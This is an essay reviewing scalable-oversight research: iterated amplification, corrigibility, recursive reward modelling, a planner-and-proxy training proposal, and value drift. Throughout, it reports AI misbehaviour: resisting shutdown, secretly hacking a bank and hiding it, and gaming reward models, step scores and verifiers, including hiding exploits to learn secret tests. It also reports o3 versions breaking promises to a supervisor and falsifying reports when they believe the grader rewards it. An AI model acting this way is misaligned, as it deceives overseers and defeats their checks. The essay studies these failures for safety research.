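The experiments also show how errors pass from simpler questions to harder ones. X was always a little less accurate than the team it was imitating. The team was slightly less accurate on questions of a given depth than X was on questions one level simpler, because several subanswers have to be right at once. If H needs two subanswers and each is independently right 95% of the time, both are right only about 90% of the time. These errors did not build up enough to stop the method from solving the puzzles.

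In these experiments, H was a hand-coded algorithm, not a person, and it split each puzzle in the way its designers had chosen. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments therefore provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions that such tasks would need. Later experiments with human judges come closer to answering these questions.

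The puzzles also contain no value judgements. Each has one correct answer, so X could not learn anybody's priorities from the way H combined the pieces. The results are good evidence that training can stay stable when the target keeps changing and nobody supplies the right answers. They do not show whether X would learn H's values as well as H's skills, which is what matters for alignment.

### Following a person who changes

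Iterated amplification does not store a final goal. If H starts to care more about noise when comparing transit systems, H will begin to ask about noise, H′ will learn to ask about it too, and X will learn from the new answers. Christiano and colleagues keep updating H′ because X changes, but the same updates would also pass on changes in H. They did not test this because their H was a fixed algorithm.

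The loop would also take time to update X. If H changes how a simple question should be answered, X has to relearn that answer before it can relearn the answers that depend on it, and a deep question may depend on many layers of simpler ones. In the meantime, X could combine new priorities at the top layer with old ones at lower layers. Once training stops, X keeps whatever values it has learned.

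Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, has also written about what such a system should aim at. He calls an agent act-based if it considers what its user would want it to do next, rather than pursuing a long-run goal for the world. He means what the user would want after thinking it over. In chess, a player's long-run preference is to win, and their first instinct might be to castle. Their short-term preference on reflection is the next move they would choose after hours of analysis. Someone who asks an AI to make money would, on reflection, also want to stay in control of any company it sets up.

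This approach is closest to a cross between two notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compared: myopic reward, which counts only the current step, and privileged reward, which is based on one chosen state of mind. It might do better than myopic reward for Derek, because with enough thought he may foresee that he would hate being a poet. But somebody still has to guess what a person would conclude on reflection. If the AI meets Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist, it has to work out what a conspiracy theorist would want after long thought, which may differ from what Bob would have wanted before his conversion.

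People usually want to be able to correct their AI. In his 2017 post *Corrigibility*, Christiano calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed, helps them clarify their preferences and leaves them in effective control. He argues that an act-based agent will be corrigible if its user wants it to be. It turns off when the user presses the off button because the user wants it to at that moment. An agent with a long-run goal of its own has a reason to resist, since it cannot pursue the goal once it is off.

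Christiano then claims that a sufficiently corrigible agent tends to become more so. An agent with a slightly wrong idea of what its user wants can still predict that the user would like the mistake corrected, so it helps to correct it and tries to give any successor a more accurate idea than its own. By contrast, an agent that pursues its own flawed copy of the user's values would pass the flaws on. Christiano calls the region around corrigibility a broad basin of attraction, meaning that designers only have to get close enough and the agent will help correct the remaining errors.

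If he is right, the team in amplification would keep correcting the small drifts in values that could occur each time it grows, unless the drift became large enough to destroy corrigibility itself. Corrigibility would also help when the user's values change, because an outdated idea of what the user wants is another mistake the agent would help fix.

Christiano describes the argument as informal. He accepts that some small changes to an AI's design could still move the AI out of the basin, and that a system that learned corrigibility from examples may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

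The alignment researcher Max Harms agrees that there is a basin but doubts that training an AI to satisfy people's local preferences will put it in that basin. When Harms asks a robot for coffee, he mostly wants coffee, and very few of his short-term preferences are about whether he can correct the robot. A robot that serves all these preferences together can therefore trade some of his control for something he wants more. An AI that has learned to seek signs of approval could conclude that resisting shutdown would lose it some approval now but gain it more later. Some people would also prefer not to be consulted, for instance on a battlefield where consultation is a burden, and an AI that follows their preferences would stop consulting them.

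Harms also argues that being nearly aligned does not motivate an AI to become more aligned. An AI might give 90% of its weight to helping people get what they want and 10% to making them smile. Removing the second goal would make it do worse by its current standards, so it has no reason to remove it. On this view, developers have to train an AI directly to value being corrected.

Harms would therefore make corrigibility the AI's only goal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argues for an AI that defers entirely to its operators and has no views about how the world ought to be, and says that no AI company is working on this. But he concedes that such an AI would be very easy to misuse, and he has reported that his attempt at a mathematical measure of corrigibility failed badly.

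The disagreement is largely about how much people want control compared with everything else they want. Christiano can reply that anyone who thought carefully about a powerful AI would put control near the top. That seems right for dramatic cases, such as an AI resisting shutdown. It is less convincing for the many small occasions when being consulted is a nuisance. Those occasions matter because an AI needs to be allowed to ask people what they want if it is to follow their changing values.

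### What splitting a task can lose

Even if H and every copy of X are corrigible, the team may not be. Christiano gives an example in *Universality and security amplification*. Someone asks one copy what the user wants, and it describes the user's values. They then ask another copy which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question seems harmless, but together they produce an AI that optimises for a fixed estimate of what the user wants and has no reason to let the user revise that estimate.

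Christiano later suggested changing the second question to ask what the AI should do given a best guess about the user's values. This version leaves room for finding out more and asking the user, and unlike the original, it can cope with values that change. Because a difference of a few words can matter this much, H, the person coordinating the copies, has to know which ways of combining answers are dangerous. Christiano admits that good sense alone will not be enough for this. Yudkowsky objects more generally that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned itself.

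The computer scientist Wei Dai raised a different problem in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). A fluent translator can turn an English sentence into French without being able to explain how. The translator can use this tacit knowledge only when they see the whole sentence in context. If a system cuts the sentence into fragments and shows each person only one, nobody can use it.

Dai argues that people's sense of how to be helpful works in the same way. They use a lifetime's experience of other people to work out what a request means, what the person making it would mind and when to check with them. They cannot write most of this down. A system built from small fragments would therefore be too literal and often fail to notice that a request was ambiguous.

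Christiano wants to keep the pieces small because a long message could contain an argument persuasive enough to turn H against the task. Adding more people would not help, because the same argument would work on all of them. Short, common questions are safer because developers can test them in advance. Someone who checks one every 30 seconds gets through about 200,000 in a working year. Christiano thinks a team could feasibly test whether 100 million random questions contain such an attack, and he would feel fairly safe relying on that many.

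He replies to Dai that he would split the tasks anyway and accept the loss. H becomes what he calls an impoverished overseer, who can respond only to the billion most common queries. After enough splitting, the system may know no French and be able only to suggest a dictionary. It would then have to relearn what it had lost from outside sources, including human experts. He says a key question is whether enough copies of such a limited overseer could still reason their way to anything important.

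Dai still objected that if the system learns to understand people from outside sources, it is unclear what amplification adds to ordinary machine learning. Learning from outside experts also brings back the original dilemma, because large questions could manipulate the experts and small ones would not draw out what they know.

Dai and Christiano worked through one example in detail. Dai picked a sentence saying that "some of the undisciplined children in his class" could not sit still for more than a few seconds. It can mean that this was true of only some of the undisciplined children, or that the class had some undisciplined children and they generally could not sit still. A fluent reader might notice both meanings at once. Christiano sketched a procedure that splits the sentence in two at every possible point, asks for the likely meanings of each half, and then asks which combinations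 are plausible. It found the first meaning, but he was not sure that it could find the second without searching a very large database of sentences.

They also disagreed about what kind of failure this is. Dai imagines asking an AI to make him money. The AI secretly hacks his bank because it does not know that he would think this wrong. Christiano calls that a failure of competence, and an easy one to avoid. He would call the AI incorrigible if it hid the hack to prevent Dai from correcting it. The distinction helps engineers decide what to fix, but in both cases the AI has done something Dai would never endorse.

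Language models have changed this argument somewhat. In the 2018 design, X starts by answering at random and learns everything from H. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing already has knowledge of French, and a good deal of knowledge about what people object to, before H asks it anything. That makes the overly literal overseer less likely. But this knowledge comes from ordinary machine learning, as Dai predicted, and it reflects the people who wrote the text at the time they wrote it.

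The argument about tacit knowledge still matters for changing values, because people often feel that something is wrong before they can say why. Someone who has recently begun to dislike how a plan treats one group of people may notice this only when they see the whole plan. A judge who sees only fragments would find nothing to object to, so the change would never enter the training data.

### Recursive reward modelling

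In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues have a person evaluate the finished work, and they split that evaluation into parts. They assume that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. This assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer is as hard as finding it, but they expect it to hold if the person also asks for an explanation.

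The user first trains an agent, A₁, with a reward model built from their feedback. The user then trains a second agent, A₂, on a harder task, and A₁ helps evaluate the results. In general, A_{k−1} helps the user judge A_k. The helping agent can look up background information, summarise long material, or solve smaller problems that the user gives it.

Leike and colleagues give the example of training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for every piece of feedback would take far too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The user uses these reports to give feedback on the novel. Each helper has an easier job than the novelist, and the user trains the helpers the same way.

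Leike and colleagues describe the method as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. The user only has to evaluate outcomes, not show how to reason through a problem. But the split has to cover every aspect of the evaluation. If no helper looks at some aspect of the novel, the agent may change that aspect in any way, including for the worse. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to split the evaluation and another could point out what the proposal omits. They leave open whether mistakes grow from one agent to the next or the training can be set up to dampen them.

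In the original paper, the user gives feedback at every step, and the earlier agent only assists. Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a company in which the user teaches employees their jobs, teaches managers how to evaluate those employees and gives instructions to the chief executive. The user's continuing role contradicts the objection from Mai and colleagues that this method removes people after the first round. In the same sentence as that objection, they themselves describe a weaker model that helps a user give feedback to a stronger one.

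Leike and colleagues also want people to keep giving feedback while an agent trains, because without new feedback the agent can exploit loopholes in its reward model. In an earlier experiment with Atari games, researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent found loopholes, so its score according to the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed.

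Mai and colleagues' reading is closer to that of a broad survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), which describes a first agent that learns from human feedback alone and trained agents that then provide the feedback for their successors. A developer could build such a system, and it would have the fault that Mai and colleagues describe.

The original version has a milder form of the same problem. Leike and colleagues expect the user to do a shrinking share of the evaluation as tasks get harder, and to leave more of the details to agents they have come to trust. The user still applies their current values when making the final judgment, but the reports they rely on reflect what they cared about when they trained the helpers. Suppose the user evaluating the novel has recently come to object to stories that glamorize cruelty. If no helper reports on that, the user may approve a book they would have rejected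 had they read it. Keeping such a system up to date would mean retraining the helpers as well as asking the user again. Leike and colleagues do suggest training all the agents together, but their reason is to make sure the helpers practise on the kind of work they will have to assess.

Both 2018 methods keep a person in contact with the whole task. In iterated amplification, the person, or a model that imitates them, combines the parts. In recursive reward modelling, the person judges the finished result with help. But in Mai and colleagues' proposal, the human-level judge sees only subtasks, and a program checks whether the complete solution is correct, not whether anyone would endorse it.

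## A planner that splits the task and a proxy that judges the parts

Iterated amplification assumes that a person can split hard tasks sensibly. In *Towards Scalable Alignment of Reasoning Models*, slides for a talk, Mai calls this a strong assumption and says the method is very expensive. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) say they know of no leading AI system trained this way.

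Mai and colleagues therefore have a trained planner split the task and give the subtasks to a human-level proxy, an AI that stands in for people. They think such a planner is feasible because reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned to plan and to correct themselves from little more than rewards for right answers. Later work supports this view. For example, *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) trains one model to plan how to research a question and another to answer it, with a separate reward for each. However, it aims to improve answers and doesn't address alignment.

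### The training loop

Besides the planner and the proxy, the method needs a verifier, a program that checks whether a complete solution is correct. Training on a hard task X goes as follows:

1. The planner splits X into subtasks t₁, …, tₙ.
2. The proxy solves each subtask tᵢ, which gives a partial solution sᵢ.
3. The proxy judges each sᵢ and gives it an alignment score rᵢ.
4. The planner recombines the partial solutions into a complete solution S.
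5. The verifier checks S against X and gives it a correctness score R.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the planner to earn a higher total reward, R + r₁ + … + rₙ, or R + Σrᵢ for short.

An outer loop retrains the proxy on people's feedback before each round of hard tasks.

The proxy both solves the subtasks and scores the solutions, so the planner can raise the alignment scores only by choosing different subtasks. In the pseudo-code, the judging step receives only the partial solution sᵢ, not the subtask or the whole task. This may be shorthand, and a real system would surely show the proxy the subtask too. But the proxy would still score each solution before the planner combines them, so it could not take into account how the planner uses them.

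### A worked example

Suppose a city wants a program that assigns 20,000 children to schools. The real program might be far too long for anyone to judge, but a sketch of it can be short. The planner asks the proxy for four things, and the proxy scores its own solutions from 0 to 1:

| Subtask | Alignment score |
|---|---|
| Rank children by how hard a long journey would be for them | 0.8 |
| Find the nearest school with a free place for a given child | 1.0 |
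| Reserve a place for a given child at a given school | 1.0 |
| Write the letter that tells a family the result | 0.9 |

The alignment scores add up to 3.7. The verifier gives 1 if every child has exactly one place and no school is over capacity, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the planner tries three ways of recombining these parts. The first program ranks the children and assigns them in that order, so a child who uses a wheelchair gets a nearby school before the nearby schools fill up. The second assigns the children in alphabetical order by surname and uses the ranking only to decide whose letter to post first, so a child named Young who uses a wheelchair may have to cross the city every day. Both programs pass the verifier and earn 4.7. The third doesn't reserve places, so the popular schools get too many children, and it earns 3.7.

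The three attempts average about 4.4. Reinforcement learning favours attempts that score above the average, so it discourages the version with overflowing schools. It encourages the other two equally, because the four alignment scores stay the same however the planner recombines the parts. If the planner ends up preferring the ranked version, it cannot have learned that preference directly from this reward.

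### Part-to-complete generalization

Mai and colleagues hypothesize that, even without feedback on the alignment of complete solutions, the planner learns to combine partial solutions in ways that are still aligned with human values. This hypothesis, part-to-complete generalization, is about what a planner learns from its training. It does not imply that aligned parts always make an aligned whole, and their dinner example shows that they sometimes don't.

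Their reason is that the planner may understand the intent behind the scores. This is an analogy with weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2023. A strong model that learns from a weaker model's judgements can outperform the weaker model, although this did not hold on every task. One suspected reason is that the strong model has already learned much of what the task requires. Similarly, a planner trained on a great deal of human writing has probably learned why anyone would rank children by how hard they find a long journey, and would use the ranking before the places run out.

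That seems quite plausible for school places, since people have written a lot about how to allocate them. It is less clear for the plans the method is meant for, which are unlike any that people have written about. The analogy with weak-to-strong generalization is also imperfect, because there the weak model judges, though unreliably, the same task the strong model has to do. In Mai and colleagues' training loop, the proxy never judges a recombination, so the planner has to generalize from good parts to good arrangements of parts.

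The method depends on several other assumptions:

- Developers already have an aligned AI of about human ability to serve as the proxy.
- They have a verifier for the complete task.
- The planner can split the task into parts that the proxy can solve and judge reasonably well.
- The proxy applies the same values consistently from one part to the next.

Mai and colleagues acknowledge that their paper sketches a research programme and contains no experiments, although it suggests ways to strengthen and measure the generalization. They also acknowledge that they have not solved the problem of inner alignment, in which a planner could get excellent scores while forming goals of its own.

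The authors do not appear to have published a test of the method by December 2026. The mAI alignment lab's project page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, lists only the 2025 paper and a talk as outputs. The next steps in Mai's slides are to design a benchmark for part-to-complete generalization, implement the method, and then improve its results on the benchmark.

Dung and Mai still suggest that iterated amplification may need a redesign to use fewer resources, and cite the 2025 proposal. They argue that sudden jumps in AI ability are not a particular danger for iterated amplification, because the person who splits the tasks effectively controls which skills the AI learns. A redesign could lose this advantage, since nobody has that control when the planner learns from rewards.

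### More parts earn more reward

Mai and colleagues do not work through what their formula rewards. Three parts scoring 1.0 each add a total of 3, and ten parts scoring 0.9 each add 9. If R is at most 1, a ten-part solution that fails the verifier still beats a three-part solution that passes, 9 to 4.

The planner could score even higher by adding unnecessary parts, because the formula doesn't require a part to contribute to the solution. For example, it could ask the proxy for a hundred polite thank-you notes, collect close to 100 points, and leave the notes out when it recombines the parts.

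Mai and colleagues warn against splitting too finely, because when subtasks are too simple, more of the difficult logic ends up in the recombination, which the proxy does not judge. Summing the scores pushes the planner towards this kind of split.

Two simple repairs are to replace the sum with the average score or with the lowest score:

| Split | Sum | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 parts, each 1.0 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
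| 10 parts, each 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 parts: two at 1.0, one at 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 10 parts: nine at 1.0, one at 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Averaging the scores removes the simplest incentive to add parts, but the last two rows show that the planner can still hide an unacceptable part by splitting the acceptable ones more finely. Using the lowest score prevents this, but it discourages splitting because each additional part is another chance of a low score. The planner would then do best with a few large parts, which the proxy may not be able to judge well.

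Experiments on mathematical reasoning have produced these problems. In them, one model writes out a solution in steps and another scores each step, so they are only indirect evidence about a planner and a proxy. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that summing the step scores made training collapse almost at once. The model learned to produce high-scoring preliminary thinking without going on to solve the problem. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the fault as letting a few high-scoring steps make up for wrong ones. When Cheng and colleagues used the lowest step score instead of the sum, the model reasoned about as well as one rewarded for correct final answers, after 30% as many training steps. *Stop Summation* also reports cases in which models shortened their answers to a single step or none.

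In *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), averaging rewards over steps distorted the number of steps that models used. In one version, 40% of the reward depended on the share of steps that the judging model marked correct, and the rest on its verdict on the whole solution. The trained model learned to use more steps. A problem that took it 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with simple additions spread over several steps. Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and models learned to put the entire solution into one step.

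Developers can counter such effects by limiting the number of parts, penalizing the planner for each one, or multiplying R by a large constant so that failing the verifier always loses more reward than extra parts can add. But the larger that constant is, the less the alignment scores matter. Developers may also accept the incentive and watch for its effects. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work at a computer's command line, warns that rewarding the number of tests passed can lead an agent to prolong its work just to pass more tests, though its main training run used that reward.

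Another option is to stop scoring the parts. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) trains a planner only on how the finished work turns out. The method tries several ways of splitting each task and several ways of carrying out each split, then credits each split with the average of its results. A finer split gets no extra credit unless the results improve. But in Mai and colleagues' setting, the only judgement of the finished work comes from the verifier, so a planner trained this way would get no alignment signal.

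### One judge for every part

Mai and colleagues argue that their method makes it harder for the planner to exploit loopholes. The proxy has to approve each part, so they expect that the planner would have to satisfy several independent constraints at once to cheat when it recombines the parts.

The word "independent" matters a lot here, as Mai's later work with Dung helps to show. They imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, so ten safeguards are no better than one.

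In Mai and colleagues' method, one proxy judges all the parts, so a gap in its values will affect every part, though its careless mistakes may differ between parts. If people taught the proxy nothing about children with disabilities, for example, it will overlook them throughout. The method assumes that the proxy judges consistently, and that consistency makes such shared failures more likely. A developer could use several proxies that learned from different groups of people, but those proxies might apply different values to different parts.

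In Dung and Mai's calculation, each safeguard is meant to be sufficient by itself. The proxy's checks each cover a different part of the task, so they don't back each other up and wouldn't give the same protection even if they were independent. Suppose the proxy misses a flaw 10% of the time. If all ten parts have a flaw, it is extremely unlikely to miss every one, but it still has a 10% chance of missing a flaw that is in only one part. None of the ten checks can find a flaw in how the parts are recombined, as with the alphabetical school places.

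Dung and Mai also worry that in iterated amplification, AIs working on different subtasks could deceive people or collude, although their summary table says the method has neither problem. In the newer method, a badly aligned proxy would not need to collude, since it approves its own solutions.

### Tasks that no program can check

A great deal depends on the verifier because only it and the planner deal with the complete solution. Good verifiers exist for some work, such as programs that check a formal proof or test whether software gives the right outputs. But it is hard to see what program could check a novel or a choice between two transit systems, because whether the solution is right depends largely on what people value.

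Without R, the reward is only the sum of the alignment scores, so the planner can earn a high reward with subtasks that score well but don't help solve the task. Developers could write a verifier for the requirements that a program can check, such as the capacity of each school. They would then depend on part-to-complete generalization for everything else people care about in the complete solution. The tasks with the best verifiers also tend to be those where values matter least, so success on mathematics or programming would be weak evidence that the method works on tasks where values matter more.

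Verifiers can be gamed too. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a model must work out a general logical rule from examples. Models trained on a verifier's rewards systematically gave up looking for such rules. The evaluation organisation METR reported in June 2026 that a more capable system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, went further and hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained.

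An AI judge could take the program's place. Rahman and colleagues tried this, and at first their models learned to end an answer with an unrelated problem they could already solve. The judge scored the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero. The researchers then required exactly one answer with nothing after it. Under this rule, a model trained with their best judge averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model rewarded for matching the known answers. So an AI judge can work well when it can follow the whole solution, whereas Mai and colleagues' method is for solutions that the proxy cannot follow.

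### Learning to please the grader

Even if developers fixed the formula, the proxy judged every part well and the verifier had no loopholes, the planner could still learn the wrong goal from its rewards. In one well-known example, a game-playing agent earned rewards for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

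A model can also learn to pursue high scores from the grader, the process that evaluates its work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking and measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

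Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI gave models false beliefs to separate the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described the grader as rewarding one thing and OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both preferences have to change together. If the documents described only the grader's preference, the model might adopt it simply because it assumed that users or developers wanted the same.

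They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then faced a programming task that it could complete only with that tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often each version broke its promise:

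| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A test in which the model could falsify reports to regulators showed a similar change. The late version could look very honest, but mostly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

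The late version also followed the grader more than the early version did on neutral matters of programming style, though the increase was clear on some programming tests and small or uncertain on others. Its choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law changed much less. These results come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably. But they cite signs of something similar in newer models. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8 found traces of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the task did not mention grading and the model did not write about it.

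The forum post *Physics of RL* offers one reason why reward-seeking might grow. In its simple mathematical model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, presumably because learning what the grader rewards helps on every task, while a habit that suits one task may be useless on the next. Mai and colleagues' planner would train on many different hard tasks, and the same proxy would grade the parts of every task.

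Such a planner might show part-to-complete generalization and learn what people want, as Mai and colleagues hope, or it might become reward-seeking and learn what the proxy approves. Either way, it would earn the same high scores on the parts, so we couldn't use those scores to tell which it had learned. The difference would appear when the planner recombines the parts. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model is least reliable where nobody grades it, and the proxy does not grade the recombination. A planner that had learned what people want would give the child in the wheelchair a nearby school, but a reward-seeking planner would have no particular reason to.

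Changing values could make this harder to notice. When developers retrain the proxy on people's new values, a reward-seeking planner would soon learn to choose subtasks that the new proxy scores highly. It would seem to be adapting to those values, though it might still recombine the parts as it did before.

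## Keeping the judge up to date as values change

Mai and colleagues train the planner inside a larger loop that never ends. Each round starts with people giving feedback on a set of tasks of ordinary human difficulty. Developers use this feedback to realign the human-level proxy, for instance by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The planner then trains on every task in a second, harder set, while the updated proxy solves and judges the subtasks. After the last hard task, people give feedback again.

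People judge only the easier tasks in this loop, so a change in their values can reach the hard ones only through the proxy.

### How a change of values gets through

In the school places example, suppose parents come to feel strongly that siblings should go to the same school. If none of the easier tasks involves siblings, the proxy may never learn about the change. If one does, the proxy starts giving low scores to a routine that finds the nearest free place for one child at a time. During its training, the planner tries other subtasks, and a routine that looks for places for a whole family scores better. The city benefits once developers release the new planner.

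Suppose a round lasts six months, with one month for people's feedback and the proxy and five for the planner. If parents change their minds just before a round begins, the city has a program that reflects the change six months later, but if they change their minds just after the feedback ends, it takes eleven months, because the next round is five months away.

Developers could start using the new proxy without waiting for the planner. The solutions to the subtasks would then follow the new values after a month, but the planner would go on splitting and recombining the task in the old way for another five months. Each subtask would still be to find a place for one child, so the proxy would have no way to keep siblings together.

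In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant that closes a fraction λ of the gap at each step ends up v/λ behind a person whose values move at speed v. Such delays would add up if a proxy followed the person this way and a planner followed the proxy, closing a fraction μ of its own gap at each step. The planner would then trail the person by v/λ + v/μ. With v = 0.002 and both fractions at 0.1, the total is 0.04. Making the proxy ten times faster (λ = 1) only reduces the total to 0.022, because the planner still trails the proxy by 0.02.

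Mai and colleagues write that changes in values "naturally propagate through the system without requiring complete retraining". This is true in that each round continues from the existing proxy and planner instead of starting from nothing. But in their pseudo-code, each round also goes through every human-level task and every hard task, and the hard ones presumably take the most resources. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) criticises ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback because developers have to rerun the whole alignment process to incorporate an update. Mai and colleagues' loop still needs such reruns, though it makes them a routine step.

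Developers could save effort by retraining the planner only on the hard tasks that a change affects, but they would have to know which tasks those are. The parents' new view obviously matters for school places, and it might also matter for bus routes.

### Learning from preferences that drift

Feedback for the proxy builds up from round to round, and developers have to decide what to do with the older feedback. Keeping it all gives choices that people made years ago as much weight as last week's, but throwing it away leaves the proxy with much less to learn from.

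Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a compromise in which each piece of feedback counts for less as it gets older. They look for the present reward function r that minimises

L(r) = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)).

The sum runs over all the comparisons in the data. In each one, somebody at time t preferred answer a to answer a′ for request x. T is the present, and σ turns the difference in reward into the probability that people today would prefer a. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. If it were 1, a comparison's age would make no difference, as in the standard method.

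With γ = 0.95, a comparison from the most recent step has a weight of 1, one from 14 steps earlier has about half that, and one from 99 steps earlier has about 0.6%. Together, 100 steps of feedback weigh about as much as 20 steps at full weight. Lowering γ reduces the influence of outdated values faster but leaves less feedback to learn from.

The theoretical analysis sets γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where d is the number of features that preferences depend on, T is the number of steps, and B is an upper limit on how far preferences have moved in total. With eight features and 100 steps, γ is 0.95 if B is 2 and 0.9 if B is 8. To use this formula, the developer has to know roughly how much people's preferences have changed before learning what they now want. The exact choice of γ may not matter much, because final accuracy in a small synthetic test was similar for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9.

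Son and colleagues apply the same weights in tests on the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model, but train it directly, without a separate reward model. In one test, they took survey answers from the United States and shifted them gradually, over 100 steps, towards those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. The model then had to pick the preferred answer in new comparisons that reflected the final opinions. It was right more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore time. Adding the time step to each prompt made no meaningful difference.

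In other tests, the preferences switched from those of one reward model to those of another. The advantage grew to as much as 20% when most of the preferences had reversed and the switch was recent. When nothing had changed, the discount did no harm.

All of this drift was artificial, so the results show that the method can follow a change the researchers know is real. With actual people, a developer would not know whether a change in their answers reflected a real change in their values. Keswani and colleagues point out that giving recent choices more weight suits a genuine change of mind, while tired or careless answers call for methods that resist noise. They suggest that developers also ask people for their reasons, to tell the two apart.

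In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) address the opposite mistake, in which a model learns new preferences and loses older ones that people still hold. They multiply the usual training loss for each example by (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the model ranks the preferred answer first. The factor is 0.64 when p is 0.2 and 0.01 when p is 0.9, so examples the model has already learned hardly affect it. They also replay a sample of old examples and weaken updates that overlap with earlier ones.

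The method did better than existing ones when a model learned in turn from six datasets covering matters such as helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. But none of the six was a revised version of another. A method that protects old lessons might also protect a value that people have since rejected. Discounting and protecting are both reasonable, and choosing between them for a particular value requires knowing whether people still hold it.

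*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) tries to make the judge adapt without retraining. Its reward model adjusts to new preferences from examples in its input, including how long people took to choose, which helps show how strong a preference is. The kidney study gives this idea some support because people's answers tended to be less stable when they took longer, though the link was modest. Such a judge could follow changes in people's values almost at once, but the planner would still need its months of training.

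Developers can also collect ratings too soon. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that they usually do so at the moment of use, before people can see how the advice turned out. Someone might approve a savings plan today and regret it in a year. Waiting for the later judgement would give the proxy better information, but a year late.

### When AI shapes the views it learns from

Updating the judge quickly and accurately helps only if the new views deserve to replace the old ones. People increasingly form their views while using AI, and developers then train the next judge on those views.

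AI can change people's opinions. Besides the experiments on co-writing and conspiracy beliefs, Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues that compared GPT-4 with human debaters. When GPT-4 could tailor its arguments using basic demographic information, it was more persuasive than the humans 64.4% of the time. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may well be more persuasive. This influence need not be harmful, since a similar ability helped talk people out of conspiracy theories. But these experiments cover only half of the loop, because nobody retrained the AI on the opinions it had changed.

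*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how an AI and people influence each other's beliefs. One AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person repeatedly takes noisy measurements, tells the AI their current belief, and hears the AI's summary of everyone's beliefs. The AI weights each person's stated confidence by a fraction a, and each person weights the AI's by a fraction b. People don't account for the AI's view already including their own.

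Suppose there are 100 people and both fractions are one tenth. The AI adds a tenth of each person's confidence, for a total of ten times one person's confidence. Each person then takes a tenth of that total, so they get back about as much confidence as they started with and treat it as new evidence. If either fraction is higher, this recycled confidence grows with every round and eventually outweighs the measurements. Qiu and colleagues prove that when (N − 1)ab is greater than 1, the group almost surely never settles on the true number. At or below 1, everyone eventually finds it.

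Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust a summary of millions of opinions less than a conversation with a few friends, so the condition may be harder to meet than it looks, even with millions of users. Many moral questions also lack a true answer that anyone could measure. For those, the model illustrates how people could become increasingly certain of a view merely because they keep seeing it in the AI's answers.

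The researchers also simulated the loop in words, giving 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, opinions from a Reddit debating forum on topics such as population decline. In each round, another copy acted as an expert and summarized all the opinions, and the others updated their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust it. On all four topics, the group ended up close to one extreme. In one case, opinions began in two camps with an average near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and after 200 rounds almost all were around 0.9. This shows that the mechanism can work through ordinary language, but people are less obedient than these agents and would meet other evidence between rounds.

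Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence of the loop in 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in the users' own messages, mainly on morality, politics and religion. They reasoned that if the loop exists, this variety should suddenly turn downward when a new version of the model, trained on more recent human data, replaces the old one.

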